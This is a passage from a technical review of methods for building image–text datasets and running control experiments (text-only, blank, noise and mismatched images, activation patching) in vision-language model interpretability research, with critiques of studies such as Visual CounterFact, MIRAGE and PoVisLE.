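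The two images in a pair also differ in difficulty. DeepSeek-V4.1 answered 80% of the questions correctly on the edited images but only 54% on the originals, and the untrained Qwen3.5-4B scored 79% and 62%. The rules may explain this, because they favour large, unambiguous changes. Some of the original answers may also be wrong or debatable. A patching study would need to keep only the pairs whose questions the model answers correctly on both images, which for Qwen3.5-4B is 47.6% of the test pairs.

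The editor outputs 1024 × 1024 pixel squares, whereas photographs vary in shape. In a VLM that uses more image tokens for larger images, the two runs could therefore have different numbers of tokens, and their positions would not line up. Anyone reusing the pairs for patching would first have to match the two images in size and framing.

### Scraping photographs

Generated images are unsuitable for questions about real people. For their facts task, Nikankin and colleagues collected up to ten openly licensed photographs of each person or landmark from Wikimedia Commons. They ranked the photographs with CLIP, which scores how well an image fits a text, then kept the highest-scoring one and cropped it to 256 × 256 pixels.

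They then checked the pictures by hand to remove visual clues that gave away the answers. For example, one question is "What sport does this athlete play?", and a picture of a player holding a basketball reveals the answer even to someone who has never heard of him. Without this step, the task would test object recognition as much as knowledge about people. The ranking may have made such pictures more common, since CLIP learned from captions and may rank a photograph higher if the basketball player in it looks like one.

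Reviewers can remove only the cues they notice, and a sleeveless jersey or the edge of a court may reveal the sport as surely as the ball does. Blurring the faces and asking the model to name the sport again can help find leftover cues. If the model still names the sport, it isn't relying on who the person is.

The image and text sets also don't cover all the same people and landmarks. There are 1,265 photographs but only 416 text prompts for Qwen2-VL, because the team kept only names with a certain number of tokens. At least 849 of the photographs therefore have no text prompt about the same person or landmark. The two versions pose the same task, but a difference in results could partly come from which people and landmarks are in each set.

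### When the words are hard to photograph

Images are harder to scrape for less concrete concepts. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) examines whether image models and text models arrange concepts in the same way. The researchers started from a set of word analogies that Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", and downloaded about 5 to 10 images per concept from Wikimedia Commons.

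They discarded analogies that contained a word with too few images. They also dropped the categories for plurals, present participles and adverbs formed from adjectives, because the words in each pair had mostly the same pictures. A photograph of a car illustrates "car" and "cars" about equally well. The finished dataset, VisLingA, has 15,455 analogies over 746 concepts.

For a text model, each concept's vector is the embedding of its word. For an image model, the team averaged the vectors of all the concept's images. An analogy "A is to B as C is to D" then holds to the extent that

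v(B) − v(A) + v(C) ≈ v(D)

For each analogy, the researchers calculated the left-hand side and ranked all the concepts by how close they were to the result. Every text model ranked the right concept in the top ten more than 75% of the time, and every vision model less than 45% of the time. The right concept's average rank was over 100 for all the vision models, compared with 373.5 for random guessing.

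Gideoni and colleagues conclude that no linear map can match the two sets of vectors concept by concept, and that larger models won't fix this because the cause lies in the data. Their reasoning is that a linear map T preserves analogies:

T(v(B) − v(A) + v(C)) = T(v(B)) − T(v(A)) + T(v(C))

A linear map preserves any analogy that holds exactly among its input vectors. Analogies that hold in text but fail in images therefore rule out a linear map from text to images, but not one from images to text. A VLM's projection goes from images to text, so ruling out a linear map in that direction would require analogies that hold in images but fail in text.

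The photographs may also account for part of the gap. The paper prints five images for each of twenty randomly chosen concepts, which include "swam", "smartest" and "unreasonable". It's hard to say how a picture of "swam" should differ from one of "swimming". All five pictures for Oman come from one source, the Chief of the National Guard Bureau, so their average may reflect official visits more than the country. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that abstract words, countries and cities are hard to capture in images. Testing only things a camera can show, with pictures by many photographers, would separate the effect of the pictures from the limits of the vision models.

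Besides VisLingA, their claim rests on 37 LLaVA models they trained with different image encoders. Models whose encoders were better aligned with the language model tended to do better on four benchmarks of known VLM failures. On two benchmarks that depend more on reasoning, the correlation was close to zero.

### A filter that leaked

In another experiment, Gideoni and colleagues tested whether a VLM can name something in a picture if its encoder and language model have each learned the concept but its image-and-text training never connects them. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with an encoder that had learned only from labelled images, and left out all training pairs about concepts such as zebras, umbrellas and toothbrushes. To find these pairs, they searched the text for the word and used CLIP to look for images that resembled "a photo of a zebra". The resulting models named the missing concept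 in 21.5% of test images, compared with 87.3% for a model trained on the full data.

The team's first filter searched for "toothbrush" and missed "tooth brush". About 20 pairs got past the filter, enough to make the model detect toothbrushes much more often. When the team lowered the CLIP threshold from 0.25 to 0.2, so that the filter removed more images, accuracy fell to around half. They take this as a sign that some leakage may remain even in the corrected version, although a stricter filter also removes more unrelated training data.

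A few dozen examples are easy to miss in a large dataset, and here they visibly changed the result. This is a reason for caution when claiming that something was absent from a model's training data.

### Adding labels to existing images

Many studies use existing images and need only labels for what the images show. The simplest label is a caption, but captions leave out most of a picture. Gideoni and colleagues compared photographs from COCO, a collection in which each picture has five captions. The image vectors for a photograph of a street with red double-decker buses and one of an old city building had a cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. The similarity between their captions was only 0.44. For two photographs of small birds on branches, the similarity was 0.97 for the captions and −0.06 for the images. The two measures differed by more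 than 0.4 in about 2% of pairs. A caption can therefore serve as a matched text version of an image only if it mentions what the question asks about.

Object boxes record where things are. An annotator draws a rectangle around each object and names it, and may add relations between objects, such as "cup, left of, plate". Researchers can use the boxes to work out which image tokens cover an object, as in the study of attention sinks described earlier. Boxes are imprecise for objects that don't fill a rectangle. For example, the box around a pencil lying diagonally on a table contains mostly table. Lists of relations are usually incomplete, since a scene with ten objects has 45 pairs and annotators rarely describe them all. The cup may therefore be beside the spoon even if the list omits that relation.

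A segmentation mask marks the object's exact pixels, so it's the better choice for editing. It is less exact for selecting image tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, each token covers a patch of 14 × 14 pixels, and patches on the edge of a strawberry contain some background. The encoder also mixes information between patches, so a token outside the mask may still contain information about the strawberry.

The best-known sources of typical attributes are feature norms, which psychologists compile by asking people to list the properties of everyday things. If many people list "red" for strawberries, red is a reasonable choice for the prior answer. But norms show what people consider typical, and a VLM may have learned something else. Asking the model without an image shows whether it has.

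### Labels from another model

Human labelling is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use models to write the labels. But the labelling model may make the same mistakes as the model being tested. If both identify a grey strawberry as red, the dataset will record "red" as the colour in the picture, and the tested model's error will count as a correct answer.

VLM answers can be unreliable as colour labels. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026), researchers asked three VLMs for the colour of the object in images whose colours were controlled so that the right answer was always "gray". The models were right only 23.4%, 14.9% and 17.3% of the time, so most labels taken from their answers would have been wrong. The researchers kept VLM outputs out of the label sets for their probes.

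The editing pipeline described above is more exposed to bias because Qwen models planned the edits, carried them out and later trained on the results. Sun and colleagues also tested the planner, Qwen3.8-27B. It answered both questions in a pair correctly 57.6% of the time, ahead of two much larger models, Kimi-K3 (50.0%) and DeepSeek-V4.1 (43.4%). It may be better at this kind of question, but it may also have had an advantage because it chose which details to edit and could only choose ones it could find. Repeating the pipeline with a planner from another family would show how much the choice of planner affects the scores.

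A safer option is to have the model write labels from people's descriptions of the image. The dataset prompt in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) gives the model captions and explanations written by crowd workers and an explanation by the image's designer. The model uses these to write a sentence ending in a blank and two single words that could fill it, one for the usual case and one for the strange thing in the image. The model may still misunderstand the descriptions, but people provide the account of what is in the image.

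### A blue strawberry in four steps

Visual CounterFact, the source of the blue strawberry example, combines almost all of these methods. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built it for *Pixels Versus Priors* to create conflicts between what an image shows and what a model learned in training.

**Choosing the object.** The dataset needed objects with a well-known colour. The researchers first took 190 objects from a set of feature norms, choosing those for which at least 30% of participants had named the same colour. They then asked GPT-4o for the typical colours of the categories in two large image collections and dropped categories without a clear one, such as clothes. This brought the total to 622 objects, including the strawberry, whose prior answer is "red".

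Next they searched Google Images for each object in its colour on a white background, such as a red strawberry, and retrieved three candidates. They used GPT-4o to check whether each picture showed the object in the right colour, whether the background was white and whether it was a photograph or an illustration, and to rate its realism from 1 to 10. They added the highest-scoring picture to the dataset. If an object's images scored zero, they searched again without the colour word, which mostly helped with multicoloured things such as zebras and bees. They removed objects that failed again, leaving 575.

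To choose the false colour, they then asked LLaVA-Next, a later LLaVA model, "What color is a strawberry?" They picked at random from the five common colours to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, excluding any that were hard to tell from the original. For a strawberry, blue is acceptable, but orange would be too close to red.

**Recolouring.** Finally, the segmentation model SAM2 marked the pixels that belong to the strawberry. Each pixel's colour can be written as a hue (its place on the colour wheel), a saturation (how strong the colour is) and a value (how bright it is). Inside the mask, they changed only the hue:

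(hue, saturation, value) → (new hue, saturation, value)

The method leaves saturation and brightness unchanged, which preserves the shading and the texture of the seeds. It fails for grey and black objects, whose saturation or brightness is so low that the hue hardly shows, so the team wrote separate rules for them by hand.

The two pictures are unusually well controlled because they have the same outline, lighting and background. However, if the mask covers the whole fruit, its green leaves also change hue. Only the false-colour picture has been edited, so a part of the model that responds to traces of editing could appear to respond to colour. Running the original through the same steps and giving it a slightly different red would control for this.

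Using LLaVA-Next to choose the colours is a bigger problem, because it is also one of the three models Golovanevsky and colleagues tested. The false colours are the ones LLaVA-Next rated least plausible, and the other two models, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, may rate them as more plausible. This hardly affects conclusions about a single model, but it makes comparisons between the three less fair.

The second part of the dataset covers size. GPT-4o estimated the height and width of each object in inches, and the team multiplied the two and paired objects whose products differed by at least a factor of ten. They then pasted both objects onto one picture, one 250 pixels across and the other 80, with the normally smaller one enlarged, so a cherry could appear much larger than a squirrel. Both objects stand on a dashed line so that the small one doesn't look far away. The pictures with normal sizes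 are composites too, which avoids the imbalance in the colour part. After removing wrong size estimates by hand, the team had 877 relations.

Golovanevsky and colleagues used white backgrounds because backgrounds can bias a model's decisions. This limits what the data covers, since most real pictures don't have a blank background. The colour part also contains many animals, which make up 218 of the 575 objects.

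### 575, 493 or 469 colour pairs

The reported size of Visual CounterFact varies. Golovanevsky and colleagues report 575 colour pairs and 877 size pairs, 1,452 in all. An early listing on Hugging Face, which hosts the dataset, shows about 1,450 rows, consistent with that total. A later copy of the dataset's description, *Visual CounterFact*, lists 493 colour rows and 727 size rows. Lietzow and colleagues report 469 colour images.

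Both parts shrank by about the same proportion, 14% and 17%, so the first drop most likely happened because the team removed items after publication. These sources don't document why they did so, or why the count then fell from 493 to 469. Lietzow and colleagues apply a strict filter, but they report 469 items before applying it. They may have used another version of the release or removed unusable items without saying so.

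The differences are probably too small to overturn any finding, but two studies that both use Visual CounterFact may not include the same pictures, and this could explain a difference of a few percentage points between their results. Researchers can avoid the problem by stating the version and the number of rows, or by publishing a list of the items.

### What the text has to satisfy

Requirements on the text often remove more items from a dataset than any check on the images. Researchers usually want each answer to be a single token, for the reasons given earlier. Whether a word is a single token varies between models because it depends on the tokeniser, the part of a model that splits text into pieces.

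In the spatial task of Nikankin and colleagues, every colour in a scene had to be a single token. Qwen2-VL and Gemma-3 kept 1,865 text prompts each, but Pixtral kept only 472. A few awkward colours are enough to cause such a loss. CLEVR uses eight colours, and if two of them were unusable, a scene of four independently coloured objects would avoid both with probability

(6/8)⁴ ≈ 0.32

so that losing a quarter of the colours would remove about two thirds of the scenes. The results for Pixtral therefore cover fewer colours than those for the other two models, and a difference between the models could come from the scenes.

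Arithmetic answers don't fit into one token because all three models split numbers into digits. The team therefore measured the effect on the first digit only and made sure that the two answers in a pair began with different digits. This is sensible, but it narrows the task. A rough estimate is often enough to get the 7 in "56 + 14 = 70", whereas the 0 requires adding 6 and 4. The experiment would miss components that handle only the last digit, so it shows more about how the model starts its answer than about how it adds.

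The team removed further items to keep tokens at fixed positions. In the facts task, "Consider" plus the name had to come to exactly five tokens, a length the team chose because it kept the most names. Tokenisers tend to give common strings fewer tokens, so the filter may favour people who are neither the most famous nor the most obscure. In the sentiment task, the team discarded descriptions shorter than 20 tokens and cut the rest to that length. The spatial texts leave out the objects' shapes because shape names such as "sphere" vary in token count.

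The second prompt in each pair should come from the same template as the first. Nikankin and colleagues paired athletes with athletes and landmarks with landmarks. If they had paired a basketball player with the Eiffel Tower, the questions would have differed as well, and a patch could have changed the answer by carrying over the question. However, same-template pairs cannot reveal parts of the model that are used for all athletes, such as any that detect a question about sport.

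Researchers who search for a circuit also need separate prompts to test it on. Nikankin and colleagues used 75% of the prompts to find the components and 25% to evaluate them, and kept the proportion of each answer the same in both sets. Otherwise the search might run mostly on basketball players and the test mostly on violinists, and a circuit could fail only because the answers had changed. But balancing also makes the test easier, because a component that just promotes the word "basketball" will help in both sets. To find out whether a circuit handles sports in general, one would have to test it on sports left out of the search.

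As a last step, many studies discard the items that the model gets wrong. Lietzow and colleagues kept a false-colour image only if the unmodified model named the false colour when asked about the picture and the usual colour when asked what colour such objects usually are. This guarantees that every example has a working mechanism to study, but it can also remove much of the data. When Golovanevsky and colleagues asked three models a similar question about the usual colour, the models answered correctly for only 38–47% of such images. The discarded images are mostly those in which the false colour changes the model's answer about the usual colour, as when a picture of a blue strawberry makes it say that strawberries are usually blue. A study with this filter can therefore explain how a model distinguishes the two questions, but it has no examples of the model confusing them.

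## Evidence from removing or replacing the image

Before looking for the parts of a VLM that carry visual information, researchers need to know whether its answers depend on the image. They can remove or replace the image and see whether the answers change. This test also works on closed models, and it can save effort. If a model answers "blue" with or without the photograph of the strawberry, it probably inferred the answer from the wording of the question, and patching the image tokens may reveal very little.

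### Five controls

Each control keeps part of the input and changes the rest.

| Control | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only | Question, answer options and instructions | The model receives no image tokens, so in LLaVA the question moves to earlier positions |
| Blank image | All the text, and the number and positions of the image tokens | One uniform colour replaces the picture |
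| Noise image | All the text, and the number and positions of the image tokens | Random pixels replace the picture |
| Mismatched image | All the text, and the presence of a realistic picture | The picture shows something else |
| Question removed | The image and any answer options | The model no longer knows what the user wants |

The replacement image must have the same size as the original, since some models use more tokens for larger pictures.

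### Image contribution

The simplest way to summarise the effect of an image is to subtract one accuracy from another:

image contribution = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it

Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, so random guessing gets 25 right on average. Model A can answer 52 of the questions from the text alone. Without the images, it guesses on the other 48 and gets 12 right, for a total of 64. With the images, it scores 80. Model B can't answer any of the questions from the text alone, so it scores 25 without the images and 60 with them. Model A has the higher score with images, but they add only 16 points, compared with 35 for model B.

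A large difference still doesn't prove that the model perceived the picture correctly. A rough cue may be enough, since a kitchen in the background makes "toaster" a better guess than "tractor" even if the model can't make out the toaster. Some models also decline to answer when they receive no image, so any picture would raise their scores. The difference is also a net figure, so the images might correct 26 of model A's answers and spoil 10 others.

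*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* traces this concern back to 2017, when Goyal and colleagues rebalanced VQA, a popular question set, by pairing similar images for which the same question has different answers.

### Describing images that aren't there

*MIRAGE* shows that models often describe images they were never given. The team wrote 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" and sent them to GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and related models without attaching an image or mentioning that one was missing. On average, the models confidently described details of the non-existent image more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions like those often included in benchmark runs, most models did so 90–100% of the time.

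The researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro about five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any image. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined. Common diagnoses included heart attack and melanoma.

The models nevertheless answered many benchmark questions correctly without images. The team tested four models on six benchmarks and divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. This ratio averaged 70–80%. Lucky guesses inflate it. Model B in the example above would have a ratio of 25/60, or 42%, even though the text didn't help it answer.

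Subtracting a model's accuracy without images from its accuracy with them measures how much the images contribute. On MMMU-Pro, a four-option test of academic subjects, GPT-5.1 answered 47.9% of questions correctly without the images (829 of 1,730) and 76.0% with them, so the images added 28 percentage points. They added 18 points for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 36 for Gemini-3-Pro.

These counts also show that *MIRAGE* slightly overstates its claim that every model kept more than half of its accuracy on every benchmark. Gemini-3-Pro kept 47% of its accuracy on MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, and 49% on MedXpertQA-MM, a medical test.

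To test how much a benchmark's text reveals about its answers, the team fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the training questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray question set. On held-out questions, the model beat all the frontier VLMs they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that ReXVQA's wording contains clues to its answers. It is weaker evidence about how the VLMs answer, because the small model was trained on hundreds of thousands of questions from the same source.

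### Asking a model to guess

The result of a text-only control also depends on the instructions. *MIRAGE* tested GPT-5.1 without images using two prompts. The first gave only the question, as if an image were attached. The second acknowledged that the image was missing and told the model to guess. Accuracy was lower with the second prompt on all three benchmarks, and in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects.

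The team infers that the model has two modes and picks up hidden patterns in the questions only when it behaves as though it had an image. That is possible, but the instruction to guess could simply make the model reason less carefully. Testing several wordings, including one that mentions the missing image but asks for careful reasoning, would help distinguish these explanations. Under either one, researchers who use only the "please guess" version may underestimate how many questions a model can answer from text.

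### Discarding every question a model got right

The same team proposes B-Clean, a method for cleaning benchmarks. It runs several models without the images and discards every question that at least one model answers correctly. With three models, this removed about three quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks.

Much of that loss could be due to luck. If three models guess independently among four options, the probability that all of them miss is

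(3/4)³ ≈ 0.42

so the procedure would discard 58% of the questions even if the text contained no clues at all. Asking each model several times and discarding only the questions it reliably gets right would waste fewer.

The cleaned benchmarks contain only questions that GPT-5.1 answered incorrectly without the image. With the images, it scored 67.1% on the cleaned MMMU-Pro, so they do help it with questions it couldn't answer from text. On the cleaned MicroVQA, it scored only 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. This would be expected if GPT-5.1 often repeated its wrong answer after receiving the image, although 240 questions are too few to be sure.

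### Questions that the text doesn't answer

*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* keeps the image fixed and varies the question. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote four new questions for each of 540 images. It wrote the first by rewriting an existing question, the second and third by combining smaller questions about the image, and the fourth from the image alone. Because all four questions concern the same image, differences in accuracy between them must come from the questions.

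The team then tested six open models with and without the images. Without them, accuracy on the new questions was between 1.5% and 9.4%. Averaged over the four kinds of question, the images raised accuracy by 16.1 points for Phi-4 Multimodal, 44.8 for Qwen3.5-9B, and between 18 and 24 for the other four models.

The image contributes little to Phi-4's accuracy, but for a different reason than for GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro. On the questions written from the image alone, Phi-4 scored 3.0% without the image and 10.0% with it. The text provided almost no help, and the model got little from the image either. **A small image contribution can therefore mean that the text is enough or that the model fails even with the image**, so studies need to report both accuracies as well as the difference.

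Some of Phi-4's low score may reflect bad labels, since human reviewers corrected 42.8% of Gemini's answers to this kind of question. The team says the corrections improve the labels used for scoring, but such a high error rate suggests the questions are hard to answer reliably.

The two studies differ in too many ways to conclude that these models rely less on text than those in *MIRAGE*. The new questions require free-form answers, so guessing rarely succeeds, and a reply that no image was attached would count as wrong. The study also ran no commercial models without images, partly because of the cost. Even on the original questions, which came from 21 public benchmarks including AI2D, models scored very low without images, whereas Yuan and colleagues' models answered most AI2D questions without them. Running the same models on the same questions, with and without answer options, would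 show how much of this gap comes from the format.

### Taking away the question

A model can also answer correctly without the question. If a picture shows a strawberry and the options are "strawberry", "tractor", "violin" and "lighthouse", the question is easy to guess.

*Jako Tako or Fluent?* (Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with PoVisLE, a set of 2,366 hand-written questions about Polish culture and language. The study ran the strongest models on the complete input, then without the question, then without the image. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions each model answered correctly.

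| Model | Complete input | Without the question | Without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, with reasoning | 65.9 | 56.0 | 29.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B, with reasoning | 64.1 | 51.8 | 24.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5 | 47.7 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3 | 53.0 | 4.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.5 | 39.5 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 45.3 | 40.0 | 19.0 |

Removing the question lowered accuracy by 5 to 17 points, much less than removing the image did. Kołos and colleagues suggest that the correct option often fits the picture better than the others do. Answering these questions requires the image, but many of them don't test whether the model can use it to answer a particular question. The effect disappeared in the other formats, where accuracy without the question was close to chance for yes/no items and zero for open-ended ones.

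The text-only scores are harder to interpret because of how PoVisLE scores multiple-choice items. The model receives each item several times with the options in rotated order, and has to choose correctly every time. Someone guessing afresh among four options would succeed with probability

(1/4)⁴ ≈ 0.004

and the average over the whole set is 0.38%. Against that baseline, 24% without the image looks like strong evidence of clues in the text. But a model needn't guess afresh each time. If it always prefers the same option for reasons unrelated to the truth, it will be right on about a quarter of four-option items in every rotation. Scores of 24–29% are therefore roughly what consistent but uninformed guessing would produce.

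Kołos and colleagues also used text-only runs while building PoVisLE, and rewrote or removed questions that models could answer without the image. This filtering makes the dataset a better test of vision, but its low text-only scores don't indicate how well models would answer unfiltered questions without the image.

### A blank image is not a missing image

De Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) show in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control* that blank, noise and missing images aren't equivalent. Researchers often treat them as if they were, partly because some models won't run without an image. De Curtò and colleagues gave VLMs top-down pictures of simulated traffic and asked them to choose an action (stop, slow, straight, left or right). They then replaced or removed the picture and counted how often the model chose the same action as before.

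SmolVLM, a small open model, kept its original action on 90.3% of frames when a grey rectangle replaced the road, but on only 9.7% when it received no image. The presence of image tokens mattered much more than their content. The blank-image control alone suggests that SmolVLM hardly uses the picture, while the text-only control suggests heavy dependence on it. The two figures add up to exactly 100%, as they would if SmolVLM gave one action for every grey rectangle and another whenever the image was missing.

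Larger models showed other patterns. The table gives the percentage of 144 frames on which each model repeated its original action.

| Model | Same frame again | Blank | Noise | No image | Frame from another traffic scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 97.9 | 39.6 | 39.6 | 39.6 | 33.3 |
| Cosmos3-Super-Reasoner | 87.5 | 22.2 | 9.0 | 22.2 | 47.9 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98.6 |
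| Kimi-K3 | 20.8 | 22.9 | 18.8 | 16.7 | 20.8 |

MiniCPM chose "slow" for 142 of the 144 real frames and "stop" for every blank, noise or missing image. Replacing the real frame with a blank image changed every action, but replacing it with a frame from a different traffic scenario changed almost none. MiniCPM can evidently tell a road from a grey rectangle, but the traffic on the road makes little difference to its choice. Only the mismatched frame shows this, because the blank-image result alone looks like complete dependence on the image.

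Qwen2.5-VL-72B also chose "stop" for every blank, noise and missing image. This matched its original action in 39.6% of cases only because it had also stopped on 57 of the real frames. Those stops were sensible, since the vehicle ahead was typically about 5 metres away, compared with 27 metres when Qwen chose "slow". But when the researchers mirrored the images left to right, none of its 50 "left" decisions became "right". Qwen used the images to judge distance but not direction, and controls that remove the image could not have shown this difference.

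Failed answers can also look like visual dependence. One model gave unusable output for 54 of 144 blank frames but only one real frame. The image had a strong effect in a statistical test on all outputs, but the effect disappeared when de Curtò and colleagues looked only at the actions the model had actually chosen.

### How often a model disagrees with itself

Kimi-K3's row in the table shows why researchers should also run the same image twice. Its action changed on 77.1% of frames when the image was replaced with a blank one, which would normally suggest that it uses the image. But its action also changed on 79.2% of frames when the same image was run again. Commercial services can vary their answers even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model always choose its most likely next token.

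De Curtò and colleagues call this rate of self-disagreement, s, the noise floor, and subtract it:

adjusted dependence = (1 − agreement with blank) − s = 0.771 − 0.792 = −0.021

The blank image changed Kimi-K3's actions no more than chance variation did. The adjusted figure is unstable (an identical run half an hour earlier gave 0.160), so the researchers also require the raw dependence to exceed 1.5 times the noise floor. Kimi-K3 failed that test in both runs. They don't conclude that the model is inherently random, because they had to restrict its output format to get usable answers.

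Noise floors matter a great deal when someone compares a commercial model's answers with and without an image, especially if the difference is only a few points. They matter less for patching experiments on a local model, because researchers can usually make its output repeatable.

### Hiding part of the picture

Blank images pose a further problem when the question is whether something is there. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about objects in photographs. Their "no image" condition used a black picture because some models require an image. Accuracy fell to about 50% for most models, which the paper describes as near chance.

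In a follow-up run that also allowed "unknown" as an answer, LLaVA-1.5 and the three Qwen models said "no" to every question about the black picture, so they weren't guessing. "No" is correct, since a black picture contains no baseball glove or any other object. Half of POPE's original answers are "yes", and replacing the picture made those answers wrong, so a model with perfect vision would also score 50% against the original answers.

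Mixing each photograph with 75% random noise made Qwen3-32B answer "unknown" 81% of the time and Gemma-3-12B 78%, but neither model answered "unknown" for a black picture. A study of whether a model admits uncertainty could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which replacement it used.

Lan and colleagues found that discarding a random 75% of the image tokens lowered the POPE scores of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL-4B by only about 3 points. Because the remaining tokens may contain some of the discarded information, the team also blacked out three quarters of the photograph itself. Accuracy was still 76–81%, compared with 94–98% on the originals. They conclude that benchmark accuracy is a poor measure of how much a model relies on visual detail.

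The conclusion is reasonable, but these scores understate how sensitive the models are. Always answering "no" would score 50%, so LLaVA-1.5's drop from 94% to 76% is 18 of the 44 points between its normal score and that baseline. In the run with "unknown" as an option, it recognised 92% of the objects present in the full photographs but only 61% when three quarters of the picture was black. It still correctly rejected about 95% of absent objects, so averaging the results for present and absent objects hid much of the loss.

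Hiding only the object in question is a sharper test. On questions whose original answer was "yes", the seven models still answered "yes" 67–94% of the time after the object's pixels were blacked out. The remaining silhouette may be enough to recognise an object such as a glove. Blacking out the whole box around the object lowered the range to 44–84%. Lan and colleagues also used an image editor to replace the object with an unrelated one, and six models still answered "yes" for 27–63% of 117 such pictures. The original object's outline is a less likely explanation for these answers, so the rest of the scene probably contributes.

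The margin log p(yes) − log p(no) at the first word of the answer averaged 4.56 for the original photographs, 2.20 with the object blacked out, 1.05 after the replacement and −0.14 for a black picture. The margin had fallen by about half before most answers changed, which is another reason to record logit differences as well as answers.

### When the wrong image arrives

A mismatched image can come from the same domain as the original or from a different one, and the choice makes a big difference. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) built a dataset that separates these cases. They took questions from ten domains, including X-rays, documents and video, and paired each question with four images in turn: its own, another from the same domain, one from a different domain, and a black image. They call the last condition "blank/noise", although it contains no noise.

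Miah and colleagues measured how often 14 VLMs answered a question when the image was wrong or black. Their mirage rate is the share of all 19,004 records in which this happened, and it ranged from 57.3% to 75.0%. Only three quarters of the records have a wrong or black image, so the rate can't exceed 75%. The models therefore answered between 76% and 100% of the questions they should have declined.

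Some of those answers may have been legitimate. If the question is "Is there a fracture?" and the image is another patient's X-ray, a model can answer correctly from that X-ray. The dataset counts this as a failure because the image isn't the original one. Testing whether the model used the new image would require labeling the correct answer for that image and checking whether the model's answer matches it.

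The researchers also built a detector that compares the question with image patches at successive layers of a separate CLIP encoder. It reduced the mirage rate to 7.5%, so some unsuitable images still got through. The detector could be a useful safeguard, but it doesn't examine the VLM's activations, so it can't show how the VLM uses an image.

### Two routes to the same answer

All these controls compare outputs, so they don't show where in the model the image has its effect. The 28 points that images contribute to GPT-5.1's score on MMMU-Pro could depend on a few attention heads or on thousands of components throughout the network. *MIRAGE* acknowledges that its account of the mechanism is an inference and calls for studies that intervene on the model.

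The controls also don't show whether a model that can answer "red" without an image still relies on stored knowledge when given a photograph of a red strawberry. Testing this requires a picture that supports a different answer, such as the blue strawberry.

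## Evidence from changing the image and restoring activations

Replacing a photograph of a red strawberry with one of a blue strawberry shows whether a model's answer depends on the picture. Researchers can find where in the model the picture has its effect by running the model on both photographs and copying activations from one run into the other. This is activation patching in which only the image differs between the runs.

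### One modality at a time

Suppose the question is "Is this strawberry red or blue?", and the image shows a red strawberry in the clean run and a blue one in the altered run. In the altered run, the researcher restores one component at a time to its clean value and measures how far the output moves back towards "red". Repeating this for every component shows which ones can restore the answer.

The researcher can then keep the image fixed and change words in the question, which gives a second map. Comparing the two maps shows which parts of the model respond only to the change in the image and which respond only to the change in the text. If both changed at once, the researcher couldn't tell which change a restored activation had undone.

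There are several ways to alter the image, and each changes something besides the answer.

| Alteration | Example | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Random numbers added to every image token | Almost everything the image tokens carry, and the range of values that later layers receive |
| A similar photograph | A puppy lying on grass, then a goat lying on grass | Background, pose, framing and lighting |
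| A local edit | A wooden chair turned into a metal one | Traces of the editing tool, and sometimes nearby objects |
| Inpainting of written text | A shop sign with its lettering filled in | Traces of the filling, and any layout the text provided |

### What noise does to the rest of the model

Noise is easy to apply because it needs no second picture, but it can disturb parts of the model that would otherwise work normally. Zhang and Nanda examined this in GPT-2 small, a text model, with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". Attention heads called name movers attend to one of the names and copy it to the output. On ordinary sentences, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer became "John", the heads attended to "John" as they had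 to "Mary". When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

They then restored a set of earlier heads that largely determine where the name movers attend. This recovered the whole logit difference after the name swap (a restoration score of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). The restored heads were the same both times, so the lower score probably reflects damage the noise did elsewhere. Noise also made a head that normally helps with the task look harmful.

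Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping in similar words whenever possible and using noise only as a fallback, though they don't claim that results from noise are wrong. In some arithmetic tasks, word swaps gave sharper peaks than noise. Results also depended on which words were altered. Altering the second "John" missed most of the name movers, while altering the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three. Similarly, changing the strawberry's colour and changing its position would probably reveal different parts of the model.

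These experiments covered only text models. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, tested BLIP both by adding noise to the image and by replacing it with a similar photograph. Only the last MLP layer appeared important when they used noise, but early and middle layers did too when they used similar photographs. The late-layer result of Palit and colleagues, described earlier, may therefore be partly due to their use of noise.

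Golovanevsky and colleagues trust the maps from similar photographs more, partly because they resemble the maps from changing the text and partly because research on text models also points to middle layers. Neither reason proves that the maps are right. Ablating BLIP's middle layers on unaltered photographs would be a more direct test.

### Heads that matter for both image and text

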